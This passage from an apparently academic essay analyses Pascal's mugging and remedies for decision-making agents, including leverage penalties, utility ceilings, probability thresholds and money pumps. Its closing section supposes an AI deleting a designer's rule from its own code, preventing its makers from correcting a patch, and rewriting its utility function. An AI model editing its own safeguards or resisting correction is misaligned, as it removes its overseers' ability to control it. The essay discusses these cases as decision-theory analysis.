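The lost bits matter more against a solipsist who accepts the same program but claims that only your own experience is real. You both predict the same observations, so no evidence can recover the bits. If a future containing 10^80 centuries of life depends on people like you, this solipsist gains around 226 bits. You can see from the room around you that you don't live in that future, but you can't see whether the people who will live in it will be real. If physics implied that you could affect a googolplex of people, the agent would have an overwhelming reason to explain the evidence away, and could do so by accepting solipsism.

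The leverage penalty also conflicts with the self-indication assumption, which counts against solipsism by favouring worlds with more people. The assumption multiplies the weight of a world of N people by N, and the penalty divides it by N if you are the one person who decides everybody's fate. The two factors cancel, so the mugger's threat is as powerful as before.

Karnofsky's bell curve would have a much stronger effect if a designer applied it to worlds. A world in which one of an agent's actions is worth 100 times the usual amount would lose about 7,200 bits, compared with fewer than seven under a penalty proportional to the stake. With this prior, the agent might refuse to believe it had discovered a vaccine, however many patients recovered.

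The leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty works best of the three changes. It stops the mugging for an agent whose values grow with the number of people or things it affects, at least in a finite world, and it makes solipsism only slightly more likely in ordinary circumstances. A designer who uses it has to accept that the agent could never discover it had the power to help 3^^^^3 people, even if this were true.

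## Bounding utilities, ignoring small probabilities, or accepting the result

A designer can also leave the prior alone, so the agent still gives the mugger's 1,000-bit story a probability of about 10^-301. The agent can keep its five dollars if the designer limits how much any outcome is worth or has the agent ignore probabilities that small. Otherwise, the designer has to accept that the agent should pay. Philosophers have found serious problems with all three positions, and a simple series of trades shows why it's hard to do better.

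### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed when God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works only with probability 0.999. You accept, and the devil offers more swaps. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance that the ticket works by 0.1%.

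| Trades accepted | Years of life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^-22 |

Every trade looks excellent, but if you accept all 50,000 you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of comparing gambles must have at least one of these features:

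- **Timidity:** you sometimes refuse to lower the chance of a prize very slightly, however much bigger the prize becomes.
- **Recklessness:** you would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a big enough one, however tiny the chance.
- **Non-transitivity:** you sometimes rank A above B and B above C, but don't rank A above C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If you are never timid, a big enough prize always makes the next trade worthwhile, and finitely many trades can bring the chance of winning as low as the devil likes. If your preferences are also transitive, you must prefer the last ticket to the first, which makes you reckless.

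An agent that has bounded utility or ignores small probabilities is timid. Most philosophers call recklessness fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, though they think their paradox could reasonably make you more confident in doing so.

### A ceiling on utility

Suppose an agent values n years of life at

1,000 × n / (n + 1,000)

One year is worth almost 1, a thousand years are worth 500, and no number of years is worth more than 1,000. This agent accepts the devil's first six trades, which bring it to a million years, worth 999.001. A seventh trade would reduce its chance of getting the prize to 99.9% of its present level. At that reduced chance, even a prize worth 1,000 is only as good as a prize worth 999 at the present chance, which is less than the 999.001 it already has. The agent therefore refuses the seventh trade, even if the devil offers 3^^^^3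 years.

A ceiling also makes expected utilities converge. In the earlier example, hypothesis n had a prior of 2^-n and made an act worth 3^n, so the sum grew without limit. If no hypothesis can make the act worth more than 1,000, the sum converges to about 46.8. This is why de Blanc's theorems don't apply to bounded utilities. The mugger's threat becomes negligible too. If the value of any number of lives is capped at a trillion times the value of one life, a threat with probability 10^-301 counts for at most 10^-289 of a life.

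### Savage's axioms

A principled argument for bounding utility comes from the axioms for rational preferences among acts that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if they assigned probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility. He didn't assume that utility was bounded, but Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that the axioms imply it.

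You can see why by comparing two gambles on the same series of coin tosses. Gamble A is the St Petersburg game, which gives 2^n units of utility if the first head comes on toss n. Gamble B is the same, except that it gives 3 units instead of 2 if the first toss is a head.

1. The expected utility of A is infinite, so A is better than any amount that B could pay.
2. One of Savage's axioms implies that if A is at least as good as everything B could pay, A is at least as good as B.
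3. But B never pays less than A, and half the time it pays more. Savage's other axioms therefore imply that B is better than A.

If utility is bounded, nobody can offer these gambles, so the contradiction can't arise. Savage's axioms therefore imply that utility is bounded, and a designer who starts from them doesn't need to add the bound as a separate fix.

The designer could avoid the theorem by applying the axiom in step 2 only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. But a Solomonoff-type agent considers infinitely many hypotheses, so the designer can't easily dismiss gambles with infinitely many outcomes as irrelevant. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes a similar way to derive bounded utility. It combines other standard axioms with the principle that if one option is at least as good as another whatever the answer to some question, it is at least as good before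 you know the answer.

A more common argument for bounding utility is that without a bound, expected utilities diverge and we can't compare them. Ord thinks his hyperreal sums undermine this argument, and he calls it premature to change how we rank finite outcomes because of a technical problem with infinite ones. His method doesn't answer Fishburn's argument, though, because it values B at exactly half a unit more than A, which is sensible but violates the axiom in step 2.

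### How high the ceiling should be

Fishburn's theorem doesn't determine the ceiling, so a designer still has to choose one. A high ceiling stops the original mugging but not every mugging. In a dialogue in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. The stranger says a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity, and that the brewery, which also develops vaccines, needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish one in time.

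Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the whole story has a probability of one in a quadrillion. But the Earth could support about ten quadrillion future lives, which Pascal confirms from published research. Buying the pint would therefore save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to go extinct early. Even then, the expected benefit is a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days, so Pascal buys the pint.

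Suppose an agent applies the same kind of formula to the total number of lives, with eight billion people already alive. We can compare the pint with saving one life for certain, leaving out Pascal's objection about extinction.

| Ceiling, in lives | What the pint is worth, in lives saved |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.000009 |
| 1 trillion | 0.001 |
| 10 quadrillion | 5 |

If a charity can save a life for £2,000, then £2 saves a thousandth of a life. Spending the £2 on the pint is about as good as giving it to the charity if the ceiling is a trillion, but thousands of times better if the ceiling is ten quadrillion.

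That seems to favour a low ceiling, but under the billion-life ceiling a life saved today already counts for only 1/81 as much as the first life would have. If we count all of Tarsney's 10^18 individuals, one more life counts for about 10^-18 as much as the first. An agent that gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion should then care about its own interests a billion times as much as anyone else's, just like Tarsney's average utilitarian. It would keep its £2 mainly because it might be the only person who exists.

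A utility bound low enough to stop a realistic mugger can therefore let solipsism greatly influence the agent's decisions. A bound also doesn't fix a dogmatic prior, which can mislead an agent even when every reward is between 0 and 1.

### Life near the ceiling

An agent whose utility is near its upper bound has little to gain from any improvement. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives the agent 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives it 10^80 years of happy life on heads and one more second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the bound, the extra second of misery matters more than the additional years, and the agent should choose the first gamble.

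The same agent can accept a gamble when the stakes are small but refuse a similar one when they are large. With the formula for years above, it prefers a 90% chance of two years to one year for certain, but it prefers a million years for certain to a 90% chance of two million. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that this is reasonable for dollars or apples but not for moral value, because saving a life is worth the same however many other lives there are.

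A ceiling on utility can also make the agent's best choice depend on people it can't affect. If great things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world's value may already be near the ceiling, in which case ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. Its leaders must choose between a policy that modestly helps everyone alive if the past was good and one that helps a few people if it was terrible. With a ceiling, the second may be better, because helping people adds much value only if the past was terrible.

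A different formula can make distant people irrelevant to the agent's choices. Russell's example values n happy lives at −2^-n, so each extra life halves the distance to the upper bound of zero. Adding a million lives in ancient Egypt multiplies every utility by the same factor, which doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. But if you extend this formula to unhappy lives, each one doubles the loss, without limit. A mugger who threatened to torture people would then be even more powerful than before.

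A ceiling on the utility function only stops promises, so stopping threats requires a floor too. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor even less plausible than a ceiling, because the millionth year of suffering doesn't seem less bad than the first. An agent near its floor would also take wild risks, since it would have very little utility left to lose.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, identifies a further cost. If the goodness of an outcome is the sum of what is good for each person, an agent with bounded utility will sometimes choose an option that is better for nobody and worse for some people. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a coin toss will decide how long Ann and Bob live:

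| | Heads | Tails | Expected years for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Both get 10 years | Neither gets any | 5 |
| Option 2 | Ann gets 9.9 years | Bob gets 9.9 years | 4.95 |

Option 1 is better for both of them. But an agent that values a total of n years at 10n / (n + 10) gives option 1 an expected utility of about 3.3 and option 2 about 5.0, so it chooses option 2.

Even a designer who finds all this acceptable might not be certain that utility should be bounded. The agent could treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by maximizing a weighted sum of the utilities that different theories assign. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if one of those theories is unbounded, the sum is unbounded too, however small that theory's weight. The agent is then fanatical, and the mugger can get it to pay by promising a large enough reward.

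### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to be timid is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. An agent with a threshold of one in a million ignores both the original mugger and Balfour's. It can still value lives without limit, so its utility has no upper bound to approach.

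Smith argues that finite agents can't measure probabilities with perfect precision, so any decision rule must allow a margin of error. Since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, we may also ignore those with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin of error as well. If we may ignore probabilities below some threshold, we may also ignore those below twice the threshold, then three times, and eventually all of them.

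Smith's preferred version doesn't stop the mugging. It sets a separate threshold for each gamble, and when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the threshold is lower than the probability of the least likely one, so it ignores none of them. This handles gambles like A and B above, which have infinitely many possible payoffs, but the mugger can offer a gamble with only two possible payoffs.

Monton argues that maximizing expected value makes sense if you can repeat a gamble until your luck averages out, but you only live once, and not long enough for that to happen with extremely unlikely prizes. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when only your own life is at stake, but replies that how well the world goes depends on a vast number of choices by different people, so some very unlikely gambles will succeed.

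Small risks also add up. Suppose a program runs a chemical plant, and once a minute it can save a little money by skipping a safety check. Each time, there is a one in a million chance of an explosion. If the program's threshold is slightly higher than that, it will skip every check. After a million minutes, or a little under two years, the chance that the plant has exploded is

1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

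The obvious fix is to evaluate the whole policy instead of each action. Skipping every check for two years has a 63% chance of causing an explosion, which is too high for any sensible threshold to exclude. But somebody has to decide how much to include in a policy. Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, points out that ignoring small probabilities for each individual can give different results from ignoring them for a whole population. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, the risk may be negligible for each of them, but the chance that at least one dies is about 63%.

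This repair works well against the original mugger. Even if the agent combined 10^80 independent threats, each with probability 10^-301, the total probability would be only about 10^-221. It works less well against Balfour's mugger. Suppose each of eight billion people ignores 125,000 separate risks to humanity, about six a day over a lifetime, each with a probability of one in a quadrillion. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine the case for giving priority to the distant future.

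### Dividing up outcomes

The effect of ignoring small probabilities also depends on how finely you describe the possible outcomes. If you toss a fair coin 20 times, each sequence of heads and tails has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million would ignore every outcome if it considered each sequence separately. If it counted only the number of heads, it would ignore just two outcomes, 0 and 20.

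Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten happy years. You could live those years in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, so an agent that ignores small probabilities and lists each way separately might value the offer at nothing.

They propose a repair they call tail discounting. The agent orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside both ends. With a threshold of one in a million, it sets aside the worst millionth of the probability and the best millionth. It compares options by expected value over what remains, and uses the ends only to break ties. If someone will give you a random amount of time between zero and one year, every exact amount has probability zero, but after removing the ends you still expect about half a year. Splitting an outcome into many similar ones makes almost no difference, because they stay next to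 one another in the order. The mugger's 3^^^^3 lives are at the far end, so the agent ignores them.

### Where the threshold comes from

Tail discounting still needs a threshold, and decision theory doesn't supply one. In 1777, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old would die within a day, because people of that age don't worry about that risk. But this is better evidence of what people worry about than of which probabilities matter.

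Wherever the threshold is, the agent behaves strangely near it. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, the probability of creating 10^80 lives is one trillionth of a percent below the threshold. The agent doesn't consider this better than creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher. A computer that rounded its probabilities slightly differently could reverse the decision.

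The rule also permits long shots. With a threshold of one in a million, an agent that values years without limit accepts 13,808 of the devil's trades before stopping. By then it has given up a certain year of life for little more than a one in a million chance of 10^13,808 years.

A vague threshold would match our own uncertainty about which long shots are unreasonable, but a program has to do something in the vague region, so the designer would need to add another rule. A forum post, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, suggests applying the discount twice to the devil's trades, because each trade changes the probability by less than the threshold. Any repair of this kind has to consider the trades together, because an agent that ignored each small loss of probability would accept all 50,000.

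### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks we should take the devil's trades. He illustrates the position with a choice between two charities. For $2,000, one will certainly save somebody from dying of malaria. The other will research a way of running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, with perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. If fanaticism is true, the research is the better choice, even if the malaria charity could save a billion people. Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition.

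But he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

The step-by-step argument for fanaticism needs only two premises, that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some small proportional loss of probability, and that betterness is transitive. It doesn't assume that we should maximize expected value. Saving 10^10 lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain, and saving vastly more with probability 0.999999² seems better still. You can repeat this step until the chance of saving anyone is as small as you like, and by transitivity the final gamble is still better than saving one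 life for certain.

Wilkinson concedes that some people will find the first premise less plausible than the denial of fanaticism. This seems the right response to the argument taken alone. An agent with a utility ceiling rejects the premise near that ceiling, and an agent with a probability threshold rejects it at the threshold. Defenders of fanaticism therefore need a reason to think these rejections are mistakes.

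### Rescuing people from a volcano

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, gives a reason that involves no enormous prize for any one person. A volcano threatens two islands, one with a single inhabitant and the other with four, and you have one boat. You can certainly reach the first island, but there is only a one in three chance that the sea will be calm enough to reach the second.

Suppose you don't know who is on which island, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If you head there, each person has a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. If you head for the large island, each person has a 4/5 chance of being there and you have a 1/3 chance of arriving, so each person's chance of survival is 4/15. Heading for the large island improves everybody's chances, so it seems better. It shouldn't matter which people you save, so heading for the large island should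 still be better if you find the list of inhabitants.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, each person's chance of survival is

n / (n + m) if you head for the small island, and p × m / (n + m) if you head for the large one

The second is higher whenever m is greater than n/p. With 1,000 people on the small island and a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the large one, you should head for the large island if it has more than a quadrillion inhabitants.

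This argument is difficult for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities. Each person is choosing the higher of two chances of survival, which even a defender of thresholds would recommend. Rejecting the conclusion would mean ignoring a chance of rescue that nobody on either island has a reason to ignore.

The argument runs into trouble when infinitely many people are at risk. Suppose they stand in a row. One plan saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. A second plan saves the same numbers with the same probabilities but starts from the second person. The first plan gives everyone a better chance, so it should be better. But if it doesn't matter whom you save, the two plans should be equally good.

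Kowalczyk suggests that "better" may have no single precise meaning in infinite cases. One precise meaning would favour the first plan and another would treat the two plans as equal, but fanaticism would be true under either. If a program has to choose between such plans, its designer would have to pick a meaning.

### Distant lives

Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity from the idea that faraway events shouldn't affect our choices. Suppose you can't influence another galaxy, where n people will exist with probability p. You can choose between two ways of creating people here:

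| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the other galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Option B creates | 0 | n | 0 |
| Option C creates | N | 0 | 0 |

Let N be a trillion times n, and let q be a trillionth of p. Option C then offers a trillion times as many people as B, with a trillion times the probability, so it seems obviously better. But if you include the other galaxy, B results in n people with probability p + q, and C results in n + N people with the slightly lower probability p. A timid agent sometimes won't accept a slightly lower probability, however much the prize increases, so in some cases like this it won't prefer C.

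Russell shows that fanatics can't fully accept the idea behind this argument either. This idea, called separability, is that adding the same faraway gamble to two options never changes which is better. Let W be a version of the St Petersburg game that creates 2 people with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on. Let X and Y be gambles with the same probabilities that each create one person fewer in every case. W is better than both X and Y, so by separability two copies of W, one nearby and one far away, are better than X nearby and Y far away.

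Now toss an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one person and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. This gives X and Y the right probabilities, but look at the totals when the coin lands heads:

| W | X | Y | X + Y | Two copies of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

The last two columns match whether the coin lands heads or tails. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than an option that always creates the same number of people. If only the number of happy lives matters, separability is false.

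Wilkinson's own favourite argument raises a similar problem for rejecting fanaticism. If you reject it, he argues, being unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley can make you rank a risky option above a safe one, even though you know that you would no longer do so whatever you learned about the valley. It seems irrational to need years of archaeology to change your mind when you already know what you would conclude.

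But Russell shows that fanatics face the same problem. Suppose two gambles like W are independent, and the second is slightly better than the first, so you prefer it. The first is still better than any finite payoff, including whatever the second turns out to pay. So you know now that once you learn the second gamble's result, you will prefer the first.

If these principles are restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, or to questions with finitely many answers, they are consistent with fanaticism, and with some further assumptions they support it. Russell calls the situation unstable because the general principles count against fanaticism while the restricted ones count in favour of it, and does not claim to know which side is right.

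A real program compares only finitely many outcomes, so a designer might prefer the restricted versions. But if the program's utility is unbounded, its choices can change with each further hypothesis it considers, so it would need a good reason for stopping where it does. Russell seems right that these arguments don't establish fanaticism, though they show that rejecting it has serious drawbacks.

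### What a fanatical agent would do

A fanatical agent can't dismiss Pascal's original wager as Yudkowsky did. It prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward to any certain good, so it must also prefer the same chance of an infinite reward, which is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have to choose between building a utopia and researching a way to achieve something infinitely good. They are almost certain that the research will fail, and they are right. If they were fanatical, they would probably put nearly all their resources into it anyway, and would continue until they were completely certain it would fail.

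In practice, the two goals might not conflict for a long time. A civilisation that survives and flourishes is good in ordinary ways, and it also has the best chance of achieving infinite value if that is possible. But the agent's reasons would be odd. It might tell you to give up smoking mainly because you could then live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and only slightly because smoking causes lung cancer.

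Ordinary decisions would change too. After getting the pint, Balfour's mugger warns Pascal that concern for the future of humanity will now dictate his choices at every waking moment. If Pascal drives to one shop, he passes a diplomatic building and might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he drives to the other, he supports a business whose bright orange packaging might one day provoke a politician into a rash decision. Pascal suggests treating these risks as equal, but the mugger replies, much as Yudkowsky did, that there is no reason for them to cancel exactly.

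Kowalczyk partly eases this problem. Suppose a reliable expert tells you that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25, slightly better than saving one life for certain. But if the expert's probability could be wrong by even 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. A fanatic can therefore be quite unsure whether a particular long shot is worth taking. This helps when the estimates are close, but not against a mugger who can raise the number of lives from 100 quadrillion to 3^^^^3.

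*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) examines the arguments on both sides of this debate for people who want to act morally. In earlier work that Russell discusses, Tarsney defended a view on which a safe option and an extreme long shot are often incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. On this view, a person could either pay the mugger or refuse without making a mistake, but a program would still need a rule for choosing.

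## Whether such patches weaken decision theory

Every remedy for the mugging adds something that the agent didn't work out for itself. Each addition needs its own justification, even if every agent has something hard-coded. Konrad's remark suggests otherwise, but if the general need for assumptions were enough to justify a rule, it would justify paying every stranger as well as paying none. Similarly, a company has to base its budget on some guess about next year's sales, but that doesn't make a guess of ten trillion pounds reasonable.

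The agent derived neither the Solomonoff prior nor the penalty on computation, so Yudkowsky must have had some other fault in mind when he called the penalty a hack. Philosophers of science call a hypothesis with this kind of fault ad hoc, meaning that nothing supports it except that it removes a problem.

### What makes a rule ad hoc

Karl Popper illustrated the idea with someone who says the sea is rough because the god Neptune is angry and, when asked how he knows Neptune is angry, answers that the sea is rough. Popper did not object to rescuing a theory with an extra hypothesis, as long as the hypothesis led to new tests.

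The proposal that led to Neptune's discovery passed such a test. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it. Both proposals began as attempts to save Newton's theory, so motive can't distinguish the successful one from the failed one.

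Imre Lakatos applied the test to a whole series of changes to a theory. A series is healthy if the changes predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if each change only accounts for the latest failure. Lakatos also called a change ad hoc if it didn't fit the ideas that guided the rest of the theory.

A decision rule can have support beyond the problem it removes, even though it makes no empirical predictions. There might be a reason to accept it even if nobody had thought of Pascal's mugging, such as Hanson's counting argument, or it might give good answers in unrelated cases. A rule to ignore anyone who mentions 3^^^^3 has no such support, and the designer would need another rule for a mugger who mentioned 4^^^^4.

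A restriction can also gain support after somebody introduces it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that assuming every description defines a set leads to a contradiction. Ernst Zermelo's axioms of 1908 avoided the contradiction by allowing fewer sets. Mathematicians later found a natural picture behind the axioms, in which you build sets in stages and each set contains only things from earlier stages. A designer might similarly adopt a rule because of Pascal's mugging and later find a better reason for it.

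### Choosing beliefs for their effects

Changing the prior to stop the mugging seems to reverse the proper order of reasoning, which is to decide first what is likely and then what to do. If an engineer thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, the cost of closing it is a reason to think hard about whether to close it, but not to lower the 1%. Similarly, the fact that believing the mugger would mean handing over money isn't evidence that he is lying.

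The reversal also makes beliefs depend on values. Suppose one agent values lives without limit and another cares only about winning its next chess game. They have the same evidence, but the mugger can exploit only the first, so only the first needs a special prior. The two agents would then disagree about whether there is a computer outside our universe only because they want different things.

Philosophers sometimes call a prior of this kind dogmatic. Its defenders reply that we accept Occam's razor without proof that simple hypotheses are more often true, because we couldn't learn without some such preference. If the need to learn can justify that preference, perhaps the need to make sensible decisions can justify a prior against vast stakes.

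But usefulness would justify too many priors. An agent could learn almost everything equally well from a prior that favoured simplicity but made one complicated hypothesis, about ghosts in Belgium, very likely. Moreover, almost any agent needs to learn, whatever it wants, but only an agent with unbounded values needs protection from the mugger, and a designer could protect it by changing something other than its beliefs.

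Another defence is to define beliefs in terms of preferences. On Savage's account, calling A more probable than B means that you would rather receive a prize if A happens than if B happens. A prior then describes how an agent chooses, so a designer who picks one for the choices it produces isn't being dishonest about the world.

This has some merit. Suppose one agent divides the probability of the mugger's world by N, as the leverage penalty requires. Another leaves the probability unchanged but cares 1/N as much about everything in that world. Expected utility multiplies probability by value, so the two agents always make the same choices. If probabilities only describe choices, it is hard to say which agent has the stranger beliefs.

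The difference matters if people use the agent's probabilities for anything else. If a physicist's equations imply that we could create a googolplex of people, the agent with the leverage penalty reports that the equations are almost certainly false. The other agent reports that they are probably true, but cares less about the people who could be created. Anyone who wants help with physics should prefer the second agent.

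A designer could go further and give probability zero to any hypothesis on which the agent can affect infinitely much. But if you had this prior and spent ten thousand years in what looked like Heaven, you would still be certain that it would end. A defender of the prior could reply that you might reasonably suspect you had gone mad. That reply is less convincing if astronomers discover that the universe will remain habitable forever, because the agent would still have to be certain that civilisation would end. Giving such hypotheses a very low probability instead avoids this problem, since evidence can raise it.

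### Trades that lead to a sure loss

A second charge against patches is that they can make an agent exploitable. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends expected utility theory in this way. The theory follows from four axioms, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.
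- **Independence:** if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.
- **Continuity:** if you prefer A to B and B to C, you will accept a small enough risk of C to get A instead of B, but a small enough chance of A won't make you give up B for C.

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers were coming. Gustafsson introduces the idea with a story set in 1955. A dean has offered you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. But you would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant professor at $6,000, and a full professor at $5,000 than an associate professor at $5,500, because each time the job is more prestigious and pays only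 a little less. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes you have the original contract again and have lost $60.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the obvious objection that you could plan ahead by looking at all the offers before accepting any. You would see that the third trade returns you to your original job, minus the fees, so you would stop after the first, having paid $20 for a job you prefer to the one you had.

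Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to let you stay a full professor and make no further offers. If you refuse, he will offer you the associate professorship for free, and if you refuse that too, the assistant professorship. Working backwards, you see that you would accept the last offer, because you prefer the assistant professorship to the full one. You would therefore accept the associate professorship to avoid ending up as an assistant professor. But you would rather be a full professor and $20 poorer than an associate professor, so you pay. You could have kept the same job for free by refusing every offer.

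This is a problem for anyone who escapes the devil's tickets by giving up transitivity. Ignoring small probabilities violates independence instead, and Gustafsson has a money pump for that too. Suppose a program manages a fund and uses tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst millionth of the possibilities. The fund holds a contract that pays $10 million unless a storm hits, which has a two in a million chance. If the storm hits, a coin toss decides whether the contract pays $10 million or costs the fund $1 billion. The program can cancel the contract after the storm but before the toss and get nothing.

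1. After a storm, the program would face a 50% chance of losing $1 billion, so it would cancel.
2. It knows this beforehand. The contract therefore has a two in a million chance of paying nothing. The program sets aside half of that chance, and the other half lowers the contract's value by $10.
3. A stranger offers to delete the cancellation clause for $5. Without the clause, the only bad outcome is a one in a million chance of losing $1 billion, which the program sets aside completely. So it pays.

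The program could have kept the clause and not used it, which would have left it $5 richer whatever happened. The clause was also worth about $990 without any discounting. The program would pay to give up the clause even if the contract could cost it $1 trillion.

Planning ahead doesn't help here, since the program pays the $5 only because it foresees that it would cancel. It could save the money by resolving never to cancel and sticking to it. Gustafsson argues that this kind of resolve is irrational, because once you prefer to abandon a plan, following it no longer serves your ends. A designer could force the program to follow its plans anyway, but after a storm it would then toss a coin for $1 billion. Judging whole policies, which kept the chemical plant from exploding, gives a terrible answer in this case.

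Gustafsson offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. Suppose an agent ignores any chance below one in a million, and its chance of winning a large prize is just under that. It would pay a fixed fee to raise the chance to exactly one in a million, however small the increase. The seller is almost certain to get the fee for nothing, but the increase has a tiny chance of making a difference.

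These arguments don't show that an agent is safest without a patch. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility has a ticket for the St Petersburg game, and the ticket wins 1,024 units. A fresh ticket has infinite expected utility, so the agent would give up its winnings and pay a fee for one. It would do the same whatever the first ticket won. A seller can therefore take the winnings and the fee and leave the agent with the same kind of ticket it started with.

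In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) trace this behaviour to the principle that Russell used in deriving bounded utility, that you don't need to know the answer to a question if one option is at least as good whatever the answer is. Agents with unbounded utility violate this principle when a question has infinitely many possible answers, and they will sometimes reject expert advice and pay to avoid information. *Trust in Bayes* discusses a related argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, in which an infinite series of bets seems to guarantee a loss for anyone with unbounded utility, even though every outcome has a finite value.

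Gustafsson replies to some infinite money pumps by appealing to foresight. Someone might offer you more money at every step but take it all back, plus a fee, if you never stop. You can see in advance that accepting every offer would be a mistake. But he defends expected utility theory only for gambles with finitely many outcomes, so his defence doesn't cover the St Petersburg ticket. An agent with bounded utility satisfies the infinite principle as well as the four axioms. By this test, bounding utility strengthens the theory, while ignoring small probabilities weakens it.

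### Whether a patch would last

Yudkowsky claims that local patches will fail once an AI becomes more powerful than its makers. The AI might remove a patch, or it might keep the patch and stop its makers from correcting it.

An agent has a reason to remove a patch that blocks an action without changing why the agent prefers it. Suppose an agent values lives without limit and uses a Solomonoff-type prior, but its designer has added a rule never to pay strangers. The agent calculates that the expected loss from each refusal is 3^^^^3 lives multiplied by about 10^-301. If it can edit its code, deleting the rule will seem far more important than anything else it could do.

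A ceiling on utility should last longer. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* why an agent usually keeps its goals. An AI that wants paperclips will judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, so it will normally keep wanting paperclips. Likewise, an agent with a ceiling would use its capped utility to judge whether to remove the ceiling. Removing it would lead the agent to give its money to muggers, which achieves almost nothing by its present values.

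An agent would keep a changed prior for the same reason. If it thinks the mugger is lying, it expects to lose money by editing itself to trust him. A threshold is less stable. Before any storm, the program that manages the fund prefers that its later self not cancel. If it could edit its own code, it could make itself stick to its original plan without paying the stranger. It would then take the coin toss after a storm, which its designer presumably never wanted.

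Miller and colleagues also describe how an AI might write its own patch. A stranger tells the paperclip AI that he controls the universe and will eradicate paperclips unless it gives him a few resources. Even if the AI assigns this a probability of only 10^-12, it may give in. To avoid this, it might change its utility function so that giving in to such threats no longer maximizes utility. It would make this change only if it expected more paperclips by its current standards, which usually requires other agents to see the change and treat the AI better because of it. For example, people have little reason to threaten an AI if they can see that it won't give in.

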